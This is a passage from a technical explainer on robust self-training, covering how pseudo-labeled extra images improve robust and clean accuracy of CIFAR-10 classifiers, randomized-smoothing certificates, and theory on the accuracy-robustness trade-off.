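The RST and TRADES networks differ in depth and training settings as well as data. Gowal and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by training the same Wide ResNet 28-10 with and without Tiny Images 500K. They stopped training early each time and tested every network with the same combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. MART, a variant of adversarial training, treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

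| Training loss | CIFAR-10 only | With Tiny Images 500K | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.80% | 58.41% | 7.61 points |
| TRADES | 51.91% | 59.45% | 7.54 points |
| MART | 51.93% | 58.25% | 6.32 points |

The extra images added six to eight points with every loss, while changing the loss added little more than one. The gain of about seven points that Carmon and colleagues reported therefore remains under much stronger attacks and with a matched baseline.

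The comparison is imperfect because Gowal and colleagues used larger batches and twice as many epochs with the extra images. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone a little, to 51.68%, which reduces the gain from the extra images to 6.7 points. Doubling the number of epochs without extra images lowered robust accuracy slightly, so longer training does not explain the gain.

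Network size hardly changes the benefit of the unlabeled images, which added between 7.3 and 8.5 points across twelve combinations of depth and width. The smallest of these networks scored 58.41% with the images, higher than the 53.24% the largest scored without them.

Gowal and colleagues then combined the changes that had worked best. They trained with TRADES and a 3:7 ratio of labeled to unlabeled images, and they used Swish, a smooth alternative to the usual activation function. They also used weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average of the weights during training. In separate tests with the extra images, Swish had added 1.1 points and weight averaging 0.7.

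| Network | Extra images | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original RST student, Wide ResNet 28-10 | Yes | 59.53% |
| Improved training, Wide ResNet 28-10 | Yes | 62.80% |
| Improved training, Wide ResNet 70-16 | Yes | 65.88% |
| Improved training, Wide ResNet 70-16 | No | 57.20% |

The new training procedure and a new selection of images added 3.3 points at the original network size. Enlarging the network from 36 million to 267 million weights added another 3.1. Without extra images, even the large network with the improved training did worse than the original RST student from 2019. The choice of images mattered less than having them, since the large network scored 0.8 points lower under the combined attacks when it trained on Tiny Images 500K instead of the new selection.

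Extra images also helped the large network on two other tasks. On CIFAR-100, they raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 30.03% to 36.88%, even though teachers make more mistakes when there are 100 classes. On CIFAR-10 with changes limited to an l2 norm of 128/255, they raised it from 74.50% to 80.53%.

### Robust overfitting and data augmentation

Some of the benefit comes from preventing a loss of robustness late in training. When Carmon and colleagues trained a baseline on CIFAR-10 alone, using the settings they had chosen for the student, it finished with 50.8% robust accuracy under their tuned PGD attack, well below the published TRADES network. Its robust accuracy had fallen towards the end of training while its clean accuracy kept rising, which is the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues later studied in detail. The original TRADES settings gave a somewhat better result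 but the same pattern. Robust accuracy did not fall when the training data included the 500,000 extra images.

Early stopping recovered part of the loss. Together with the TRADES settings, it raised the baseline by 3.3 points, to 54.1%. The student's 62.5% is 8.4 points above this baseline and 11.7 points above the first.

Gowal and colleagues stopped all their runs early and still gained more than seven points from the images with adversarial training, so the images must do more than prevent a late decline in robust accuracy. In their longest runs, the extra images delayed robust overfitting but did not prevent it.

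Data augmentation is an easier way to make a training set more varied, by adding altered copies of the labeled images, such as shifted or mirrored ones. Carmon and colleagues tested two stronger schemes on CIFAR-10 without extra images. Cutout hides a random part of each image, and AutoAugment applies combinations of distortions that an automated search had found useful for ordinary training.

| Training images | Robust accuracy under tuned PGD |
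|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with standard augmentation | 47.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with Cutout | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with AutoAugment | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny Images 500K | 62.5% |

AutoAugment did nothing to prevent robust overfitting. Cutout reduced it but still did worse than early stopping alone. The size of Cutout's benefit is uncertain because the paper gives two figures, 47.5% and 50.8%, for what appears to be the same baseline setup. Cutout improves on the higher figure by only 0.4 points.

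These runs did not use early stopping, but Gowal and colleagues tested augmentation with it and found no benefit. With early stopping and CIFAR-10 alone, simple shifts and mirror images gave 50.80% robust accuracy, compared with 50.37% for AutoAugment, 50.12% for AugMix and 47.37% for RandAugment. All three schemes also lowered robust accuracy when the extra images were present. Their default settings were tuned mainly for ImageNet, so better-chosen distortions might help.

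In ordinary training, unlike robust training, augmentation helps more than self-training. AutoAugment raises the clean accuracy of a Wide ResNet 28-10 to 97.4%, while self-training with half a million extra images reaches only 96.4%. One possible reason for the difference is that augmentation only alters existing images, and a robust network may need to see new ones.

Later work did find a use for augmentation alongside extra images. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet 70-16 with extra images and CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another. Croce and colleagues list its robust accuracy as 66.56%, slightly above the 65.87% they list for the network of the same size from Gowal and colleagues.

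### How random noise can provide a certificate

All the figures above are upper bounds, since a better attack could lower them. Carmon and colleagues also trained a version of the student for which they could prove a lower bound. It uses stability training, which replaces the attack in the TRADES loss with random Gaussian noise:

$$L_{\text{stab}}(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;+\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\sigma^2 I)}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big)$$

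The noise has a σ of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, so a pixel value typically moves by about 64 of its 255 levels. This is much larger than the changes an attacker may make, but the noise is random and not chosen to cause errors. Training needs no PGD steps, so each update takes much less computation.

At test time, they turn the trained network f into a smoothed classifier g. It adds fresh noise to many copies of the image, runs f on each copy, and returns the most common answer:

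$$g(x)=\arg\max_y\; \Pr_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)=y\big]$$

An attacker can shift the image, but the noisy copies of the original and shifted images overlap heavily if the shift is small compared with σ. The share of copies in each class therefore cannot change much. Suppose f gives the right class on a share p of the noisy copies, and the attacker makes a change δ of length ‖δ‖. The right class then keeps at least the share

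$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The worst case is a network whose decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change. As long as the right class keeps more than half the copies, it remains the most common answer. This holds for every change shorter than

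$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. With σ = 0.25, an image has a certified radius of about 0.21 if f classifies 80% of its noisy copies correctly, 0.44 if 96% and 0.58 if 99%. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker finds the change or what the attacker knows about the network.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Carmon and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to choose the class and another 10,000 to estimate p. They then replaced the estimate with a lower limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high, so each image's certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test images took 19 hours on two graphics processors.

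The certificate limits the l2 length of the change, while most CIFAR-10 experiments limit the change to each pixel value. Converting between them is simple. An image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so changing every one by ε gives a total length of

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4\,\varepsilon$$

A certified l2 radius of 0.435 covers every attack that changes each pixel value by at most 2/255. It also covers many changes beyond that limit, such as shifting a single pixel value by 110/255.

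This amount of noise is too small to certify the usual limit of 8/255. That would require an l2 radius of 1.74, and f would have to be wrong on fewer than two noisy copies in a trillion. Even if all 10,000 sampled copies agree, the lower limit on p is only about 99.93%, which gives a radius of 0.80, or about 3.7/255 per pixel value. More noise would allow a larger radius but make the images harder to recognize.

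### Certified gains on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

With the 500,000 extra images, Carmon and colleagues certified 63.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The same kind of network, trained with the same loss on CIFAR-10 alone, reached 58.6%. The table also shows earlier methods that directly certify accuracy when the change to each pixel is limited. One of them, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values each part of the network can take when the input changes.

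| Method | Certified accuracy at 2/255 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training with extra images | 63.8% | 80.7% |
| Stability training, CIFAR-10 only | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, one network | 53.9% | 68.3% |
| Wong and colleagues, several networks | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| Interval bound propagation | 50.0% | 70.2% |

The unlabeled images raised certified accuracy by three to five points across the l2 radii tested. The student trained for eight times as many updates as the baseline, but longer training did not improve the baseline. Stability training on CIFAR-10 alone showed no robust overfitting, so the extra images helped even though there was no decline in robust accuracy late in training for them to prevent.

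Carmon and colleagues also report certified l2 accuracy ten points above the previous best, set by a network from Cohen and colleagues. About half of this gain came from changes other than the unlabeled images. Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images with the ordinary loss. On the same smaller network, stability training raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 by 13 points and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. A larger network added about two more points of certified accuracy.

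On 1,000 test images, networks trained with Cutout or AutoAugment had almost the same certified accuracy as the baseline. Applying the noise penalty to the unlabeled images without using pseudo-labels helped, but much less than robust self-training did.

SVHN again allows pseudo-labels to be compared with true labels. The table gives certified accuracy at three limits on the change to each pixel value.

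| Training data | 1/255 | 2/255 | 0.01 (2.55/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labeled images | 80.2% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| The same images and 531,000 with pseudo-labels | 84.5% | 69.7% | 59.5% |
| All 604,000 images with true labels | 84.9% | 70.0% | 59.8% |

The pseudo-labeled images added 4.3 to 4.7 points, or 91 to 94% of the gain from true labels. This is close to the 96% found under PGD attacks, so accurate pseudo-labels work nearly as well as true labels with either kind of training. On SVHN, however, interval bound propagation had reached a higher certified accuracy than robust self-training, 62.4% at the limit of 0.01, although its clean accuracy was eight points lower.

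### From mined images to generated ones

RST's 59.53% is no longer close to the record. A Wide ResNet 94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues reaches 73.71%, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the same attack limit in a version of Croce and colleagues' RobustBench whose newest entries date from 2024.

Between 2021 and 2023, networks trained on images from diffusion models overtook those trained on mined images in robust accuracy. In 2021, the best Wide ResNet 70-16 trained with mined images still led by 66.56% to 66.10%, but by 2023 better diffusion models had raised the accuracy with generated images to 70.69%. When a generator produces images of a requested class, that class serves as the label. Pseudo-labeling remains useful for images generated without a specified class, which Ghosh and colleagues labeled with a teacher.

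## What happens to accuracy on unaltered images

Adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet 28-10 reaches about 96% accuracy on these images after ordinary training but only about 85% after adversarial training. Adding unlabeled images with pseudo-labels to adversarial training recovers roughly half of this loss.

### Clean accuracy with and without the extra images

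Carmon and colleagues' student network classified 89.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.9% for the published TRADES network. Their networks trained without extra images reached between 84.5% and 85.8%, depending on the settings, so the gain is about four to five points over any of these baselines.

Gowal and colleagues measured clean accuracy for the same network and three training losses.

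| Training loss | CIFAR-10 only | With Tiny Images 500K | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.85% | 90.93% | 6.08 points |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 88.36% | 5.62 points |
| MART | 80.51% | 90.45% | 9.94 points |

Without extra images, the clean accuracy of adversarial training varied by ±1.2 points over ten runs, so the gains from adding images are well beyond chance. TRADES had lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training in both columns, but higher robust accuracy. Choosing between the two losses therefore means trading one kind of accuracy for the other, while adding images improves both.

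### How correct labels can do harm

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that accuracy and robustness conflict. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites two versions of this idea. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness can be incompatible for certain data distributions. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the conflict to features that help predict the class but change under small perturbations, so a robust network has to give them up.

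Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness does not explain the loss of accuracy on photographs. The permitted changes are too small to alter what a picture shows, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Networks also seem large enough to represent one, since adversarially trained networks can classify all their training images correctly, with or without an attack. The remaining possible causes are a shortage of data and an optimizer that gets stuck. To rule out the optimizer, they built a problem that a computer can solve exactly.

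In this problem, the input is usually a whole number and the right answer is that same number. Occasionally the input is slightly off a whole number, such as 3.1, and the right answer is still 3. The true function is therefore a staircase. The learner fits a smooth curve to the training points, with a penalty for bending.

Ordinary training fits a nearly straight line to data that are mostly whole numbers, and this line is right almost everywhere that matters. Robust training also requires the curve to be flat around each training point. Suppose the largest number in the training set is 4. For an input of 9, the straight line predicts 9, but the robust curve predicts about 4 because the smoothest way to continue a flat step is to stay flat. The robust curve therefore does much worse on ordinary inputs, even though every training label was correct.

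In simulations, the difference shrank as the training set grew, and the robust curve eventually had the lower error. With few labels, adding 1,000 points labeled by the ordinary curve removed most of the harm. When Raghunathan and colleagues replaced the staircase with a level line, robust training helped even with small samples. Robust training also improved clean accuracy on MNIST. The harm thus depends on the robust function being more complicated than a merely accurate one. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) likewise describes more complicated decision boundaries as a widely acknowledged cause of lower clean accuracy.

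### An example with three weights

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found the same effect in linear regression, where each step can be followed by hand. Suppose a prediction is a weighted sum of three input coordinates, the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the training set contains only the point (0, 0, 1), whose right answer is 1. The attacker may add (1, 1, −1) to an input. This never changes the right answer, because the weighted sum of the added values under the true weights is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

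Many sets of weights fit a single point, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Ordinary training gives the weights (0, 0, 1), which predict 0 for the attacked point (1, 1, 0), although the right answer is 1.

Adding the attacked point with its correct label forces the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest solution is (0.5, 0.5, 1). The attack no longer works. But the second weight, which ordinary training had left at its true value of 0, is now wrong by 0.5. The cost depends on how large the second coordinate tends to be. If the first two coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1 and 10, the average squared error on ordinary inputs is

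$$\text{before: } 1\times 1^2 = 1, \qquad \text{after: } 1\times 0.5^2 + 10\times 0.5^2 = 2.75$$

The weights are closer to the true ones overall, but the remaining error has moved to a coordinate where it matters more. In general, the change in clean error is

$$L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}} = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

where Σ holds the mean squares and products of the coordinates, v is the part of the true weights that the attacked points newly reveal, and w is the part that remains unknown. The v term is always a benefit, but the mixed term can be a larger cost. Here they are 2.75 and −4.5, which sum to −1.75. The harm disappears if inputs vary equally in every direction, or if the training points cover every direction and leave nothing unknown.

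### Why imitating the teacher removes the harm

Robust self-training uses the unlabeled inputs to choose better among the robust solutions. In the linear version, the student must fit the labeled points exactly and give the same prediction before and after any permitted change. Among the weights that meet these conditions, it takes those whose predictions on unlabeled inputs are closest to the teacher's:

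$$\hat\theta_{\text{student}} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{\tilde x}\big(\tilde x^\top\theta - \tilde x^\top\theta_{\text{teacher}}\big)^2$$

In the example, the first two weights must again sum to 1. The second coordinate is often large, so raising its weight would change many predictions. The student therefore puts most of the sum on the first weight.

| Training | Weights | Error on ordinary inputs | Does the attack work? |
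|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (the teacher) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | Yes |
| With the attacked point added | (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 2.75 | No |
| Robust self-training | (0.91, 0.09, 1) | 0.09 | No |

Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the student's clean error is never higher than the teacher's, and that its robust error equals its clean error:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta_{\text{student}})\le L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_{\text{teacher}}),\qquad L_{\text{robust}}(\hat\theta_{\text{student}})=L_{\text{clean}}(\hat\theta_{\text{student}})$$

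There is a geometric reason why the student's clean error is no higher than the teacher's. The weights that meet the student's conditions form a flat set, like a line or a plane, that contains the true weights. The student is the point in this set nearest to the teacher. Moving from a point outside a flat set to the nearest point inside it never increases the distance to any other point in the set, so the student is at least as close to the true weights as the teacher is. Distance here means the average squared difference between predictions, which is also how the theorem measures clean error.

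The theorem requires an exactly linear relationship without noise, attacks that never change the right answer, a teacher that fits every label, and unlimited unlabeled data from the test distribution. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary teacher can fit every training label, and small attacks rarely change the right answer, but the other conditions don't hold. The student's network is nonlinear, its loss penalizes unstable predictions but still allows them, and its 500,000 unlabeled images include irrelevant ones.

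### Clean accuracy at small and large radii

On CIFAR-10, the theorem's prediction held for weak attacks. Raghunathan and colleagues combined plain adversarial training with Tiny Images 500K and compared clean accuracy at several training radii. They used a small Wide ResNet 40-2 for the first two rows and a Wide ResNet 28-10 for the last.

| Radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust self-training |
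|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63% | 94.15% | 95.58% |
| 2/255 | 94.63% | 92.69% | 95.15% |
| 8/255 | 95.2% | 87.3% | 91.8% |

At the two small radii, the student was more accurate on unaltered images than a network with ordinary training. This comparison somewhat favors the student, because the ordinary network had no extra images. At 8/255, the student recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points lost to adversarial training. Some of that recovery may come from the student's loss function, which gave half its weight to unaltered images, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained the adversarial network used for comparison only on attacked images.

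The benefit was larger with fewer labels. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on small fractions of CIFAR-10, the improvement over adversarial training was about three times as large as with the full set, and the student had up to 20% fewer errors on unaltered images than a model trained in the ordinary way. However, all the CIFAR-10 labels had helped to select the extra images, so these experiments indirectly used more labels than those in the small training sets.

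Training against the worst of ten random changes, each combining a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a small shift, slightly raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%. Learning from an ordinarily trained model's pseudo-labels therefore doesn't cancel the benefit when robust training already improves clean accuracy.

Training the model to match the pseudo-labels appears to be essential. When Carmon and colleagues left out the pseudo-labels, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 83.2%, below that of TRADES with no extra images.

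### The teacher as a limit on the student

The extra images might also improve clean accuracy simply because they add training data. Carmon and colleagues tested this with ordinary self-training, in which a student trained on the same images and pseudo-labels but without attacks. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 96.0% for the teacher, and its robust accuracy under their PGD attack was 0%. This 0.4-point gain in clean accuracy exceeds the usual variation between runs of about 0.1 points, but it is small compared with the four to six points that robust students gain. Most of a robust student's gain therefore comes from recovering clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

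With plenty of unlabeled data, a student approaches a smoothed copy of its teacher. It differs from the teacher only where stability or the labeled data require it to, and it keeps the teacher's other errors. Suppose the regression example had a fourth coordinate that has a true weight of 1, is zero in the training point, and is not changed by any attack. The teacher would give this coordinate a weight of 0, and so would the student, however many unlabeled inputs it saw. A student trained on photographs keeps its teacher's consistent mistakes for the same reason.

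On SVHN, the robust student and the ordinary self-trained student had the same accuracy on unaltered images, half a point above their teacher's, so robustness at a radius of 4/255 did not lower it. True labels for the extra images would have raised the ordinary student's accuracy by 1.1 points but the robust student's by only 0.4.

A student can also do better than its teacher. When Carmon and colleagues kept only a few thousand CIFAR-10 labels, the robust student had slightly higher clean accuracy than the teacher that labeled its images, possibly because some of a weak teacher's errors are erratic and a student that has to keep its predictions stable cannot reproduce them all. Similarly, the regression student improves on its teacher because the stability condition supplies information that the labels did not.

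With all 50,000 labels, the student's accuracy is 89.7%, far below the teacher's 96.0%. Most of that gap must come from something other than the teacher's mistakes, so a more accurate teacher would probably not close it.

### Whether more data would close the gap

In their 2019 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on increasing fractions of CIFAR-10 at perturbation radii from 1/255 to 4/255. The difference in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, and they extrapolated that enough data should eliminate the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. But their largest training set had 50,000 images, and they did not include the usual radius of 8/255. Their 2020 paper leaves open whether enough unlabeled data could remove the trade-off completely.

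That paper also discusses a result by Min, Chen and Karbasi, who proved in a simple model that the trade-off persists even with unlimited data if the attacker can change the right answer, but disappears if the attacker is weak. A change of 8/255 rarely alters what a picture shows, so by this reasoning the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 should vanish with enough data.

In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, clean accuracy stayed near 91% whether they used 200,000 extra web images or a million, about five points below ordinary training. However, the images in the larger pools were less relevant, and the network stayed the same size. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a similar pattern for networks with certified robustness. Each doubling of the training set helped less, and the gains from generated images eventually diminished when network size was fixed. The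 paper suggests that the lower quality of generated images may be partly responsible.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, matched robust networks from the RobustBench ranking with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were 7.59 points less accurate on average, but this average includes many older networks. Mean clean accuracy rose from 87.0% for networks published in 2019 to 91.4% for those published in 2024, and the ten most robust networks averaged 93.65%. The most robust network, by Amini and colleagues, had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Clean and robust accuracy have therefore risen together, but larger networks and better training contributed to this as well as data.

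The remaining gap depends strongly on the task. When changes were limited to an l2 length of 0.5, which is a weaker attack, the most robust network had 95.51% clean accuracy, slightly above the 95.34% of the ordinary network Bunzel matched it with. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the average gap was 17.47 points. These figures are approximate because just over half of the matches pair similar rather than identical designs, and the ordinary networks' accuracies come from published results with different training procedures.

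A network can gain clean accuracy by losing robustness, so high clean accuracy alone doesn't show that the trade-off is gone. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks on a mix of unaltered images and images attacked at several strengths. A Wide ResNet 28-10 trained this way reached 94.19% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.27% robust accuracy at 8/255. Giving unaltered images more weight raised clean accuracy to 94.56% but lowered robust accuracy to 46.63%.

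*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) also argues, from a theoretical model, that some of the loss comes from adversarial training itself. In the model, each class has two features, and some images contain both. Learning the second feature always reduces the clean error on the training data. But once a network has learned the first feature, images that contain both can keep it from learning the second during adversarial training. The network then cannot reliably recognize images that contain only the second feature. If real networks behave like this, collecting more images of the same kind would not recover all the lost accuracy. A teacher that has learned both features might help, because training on its pseudo-labels encourages the student to learn the second.
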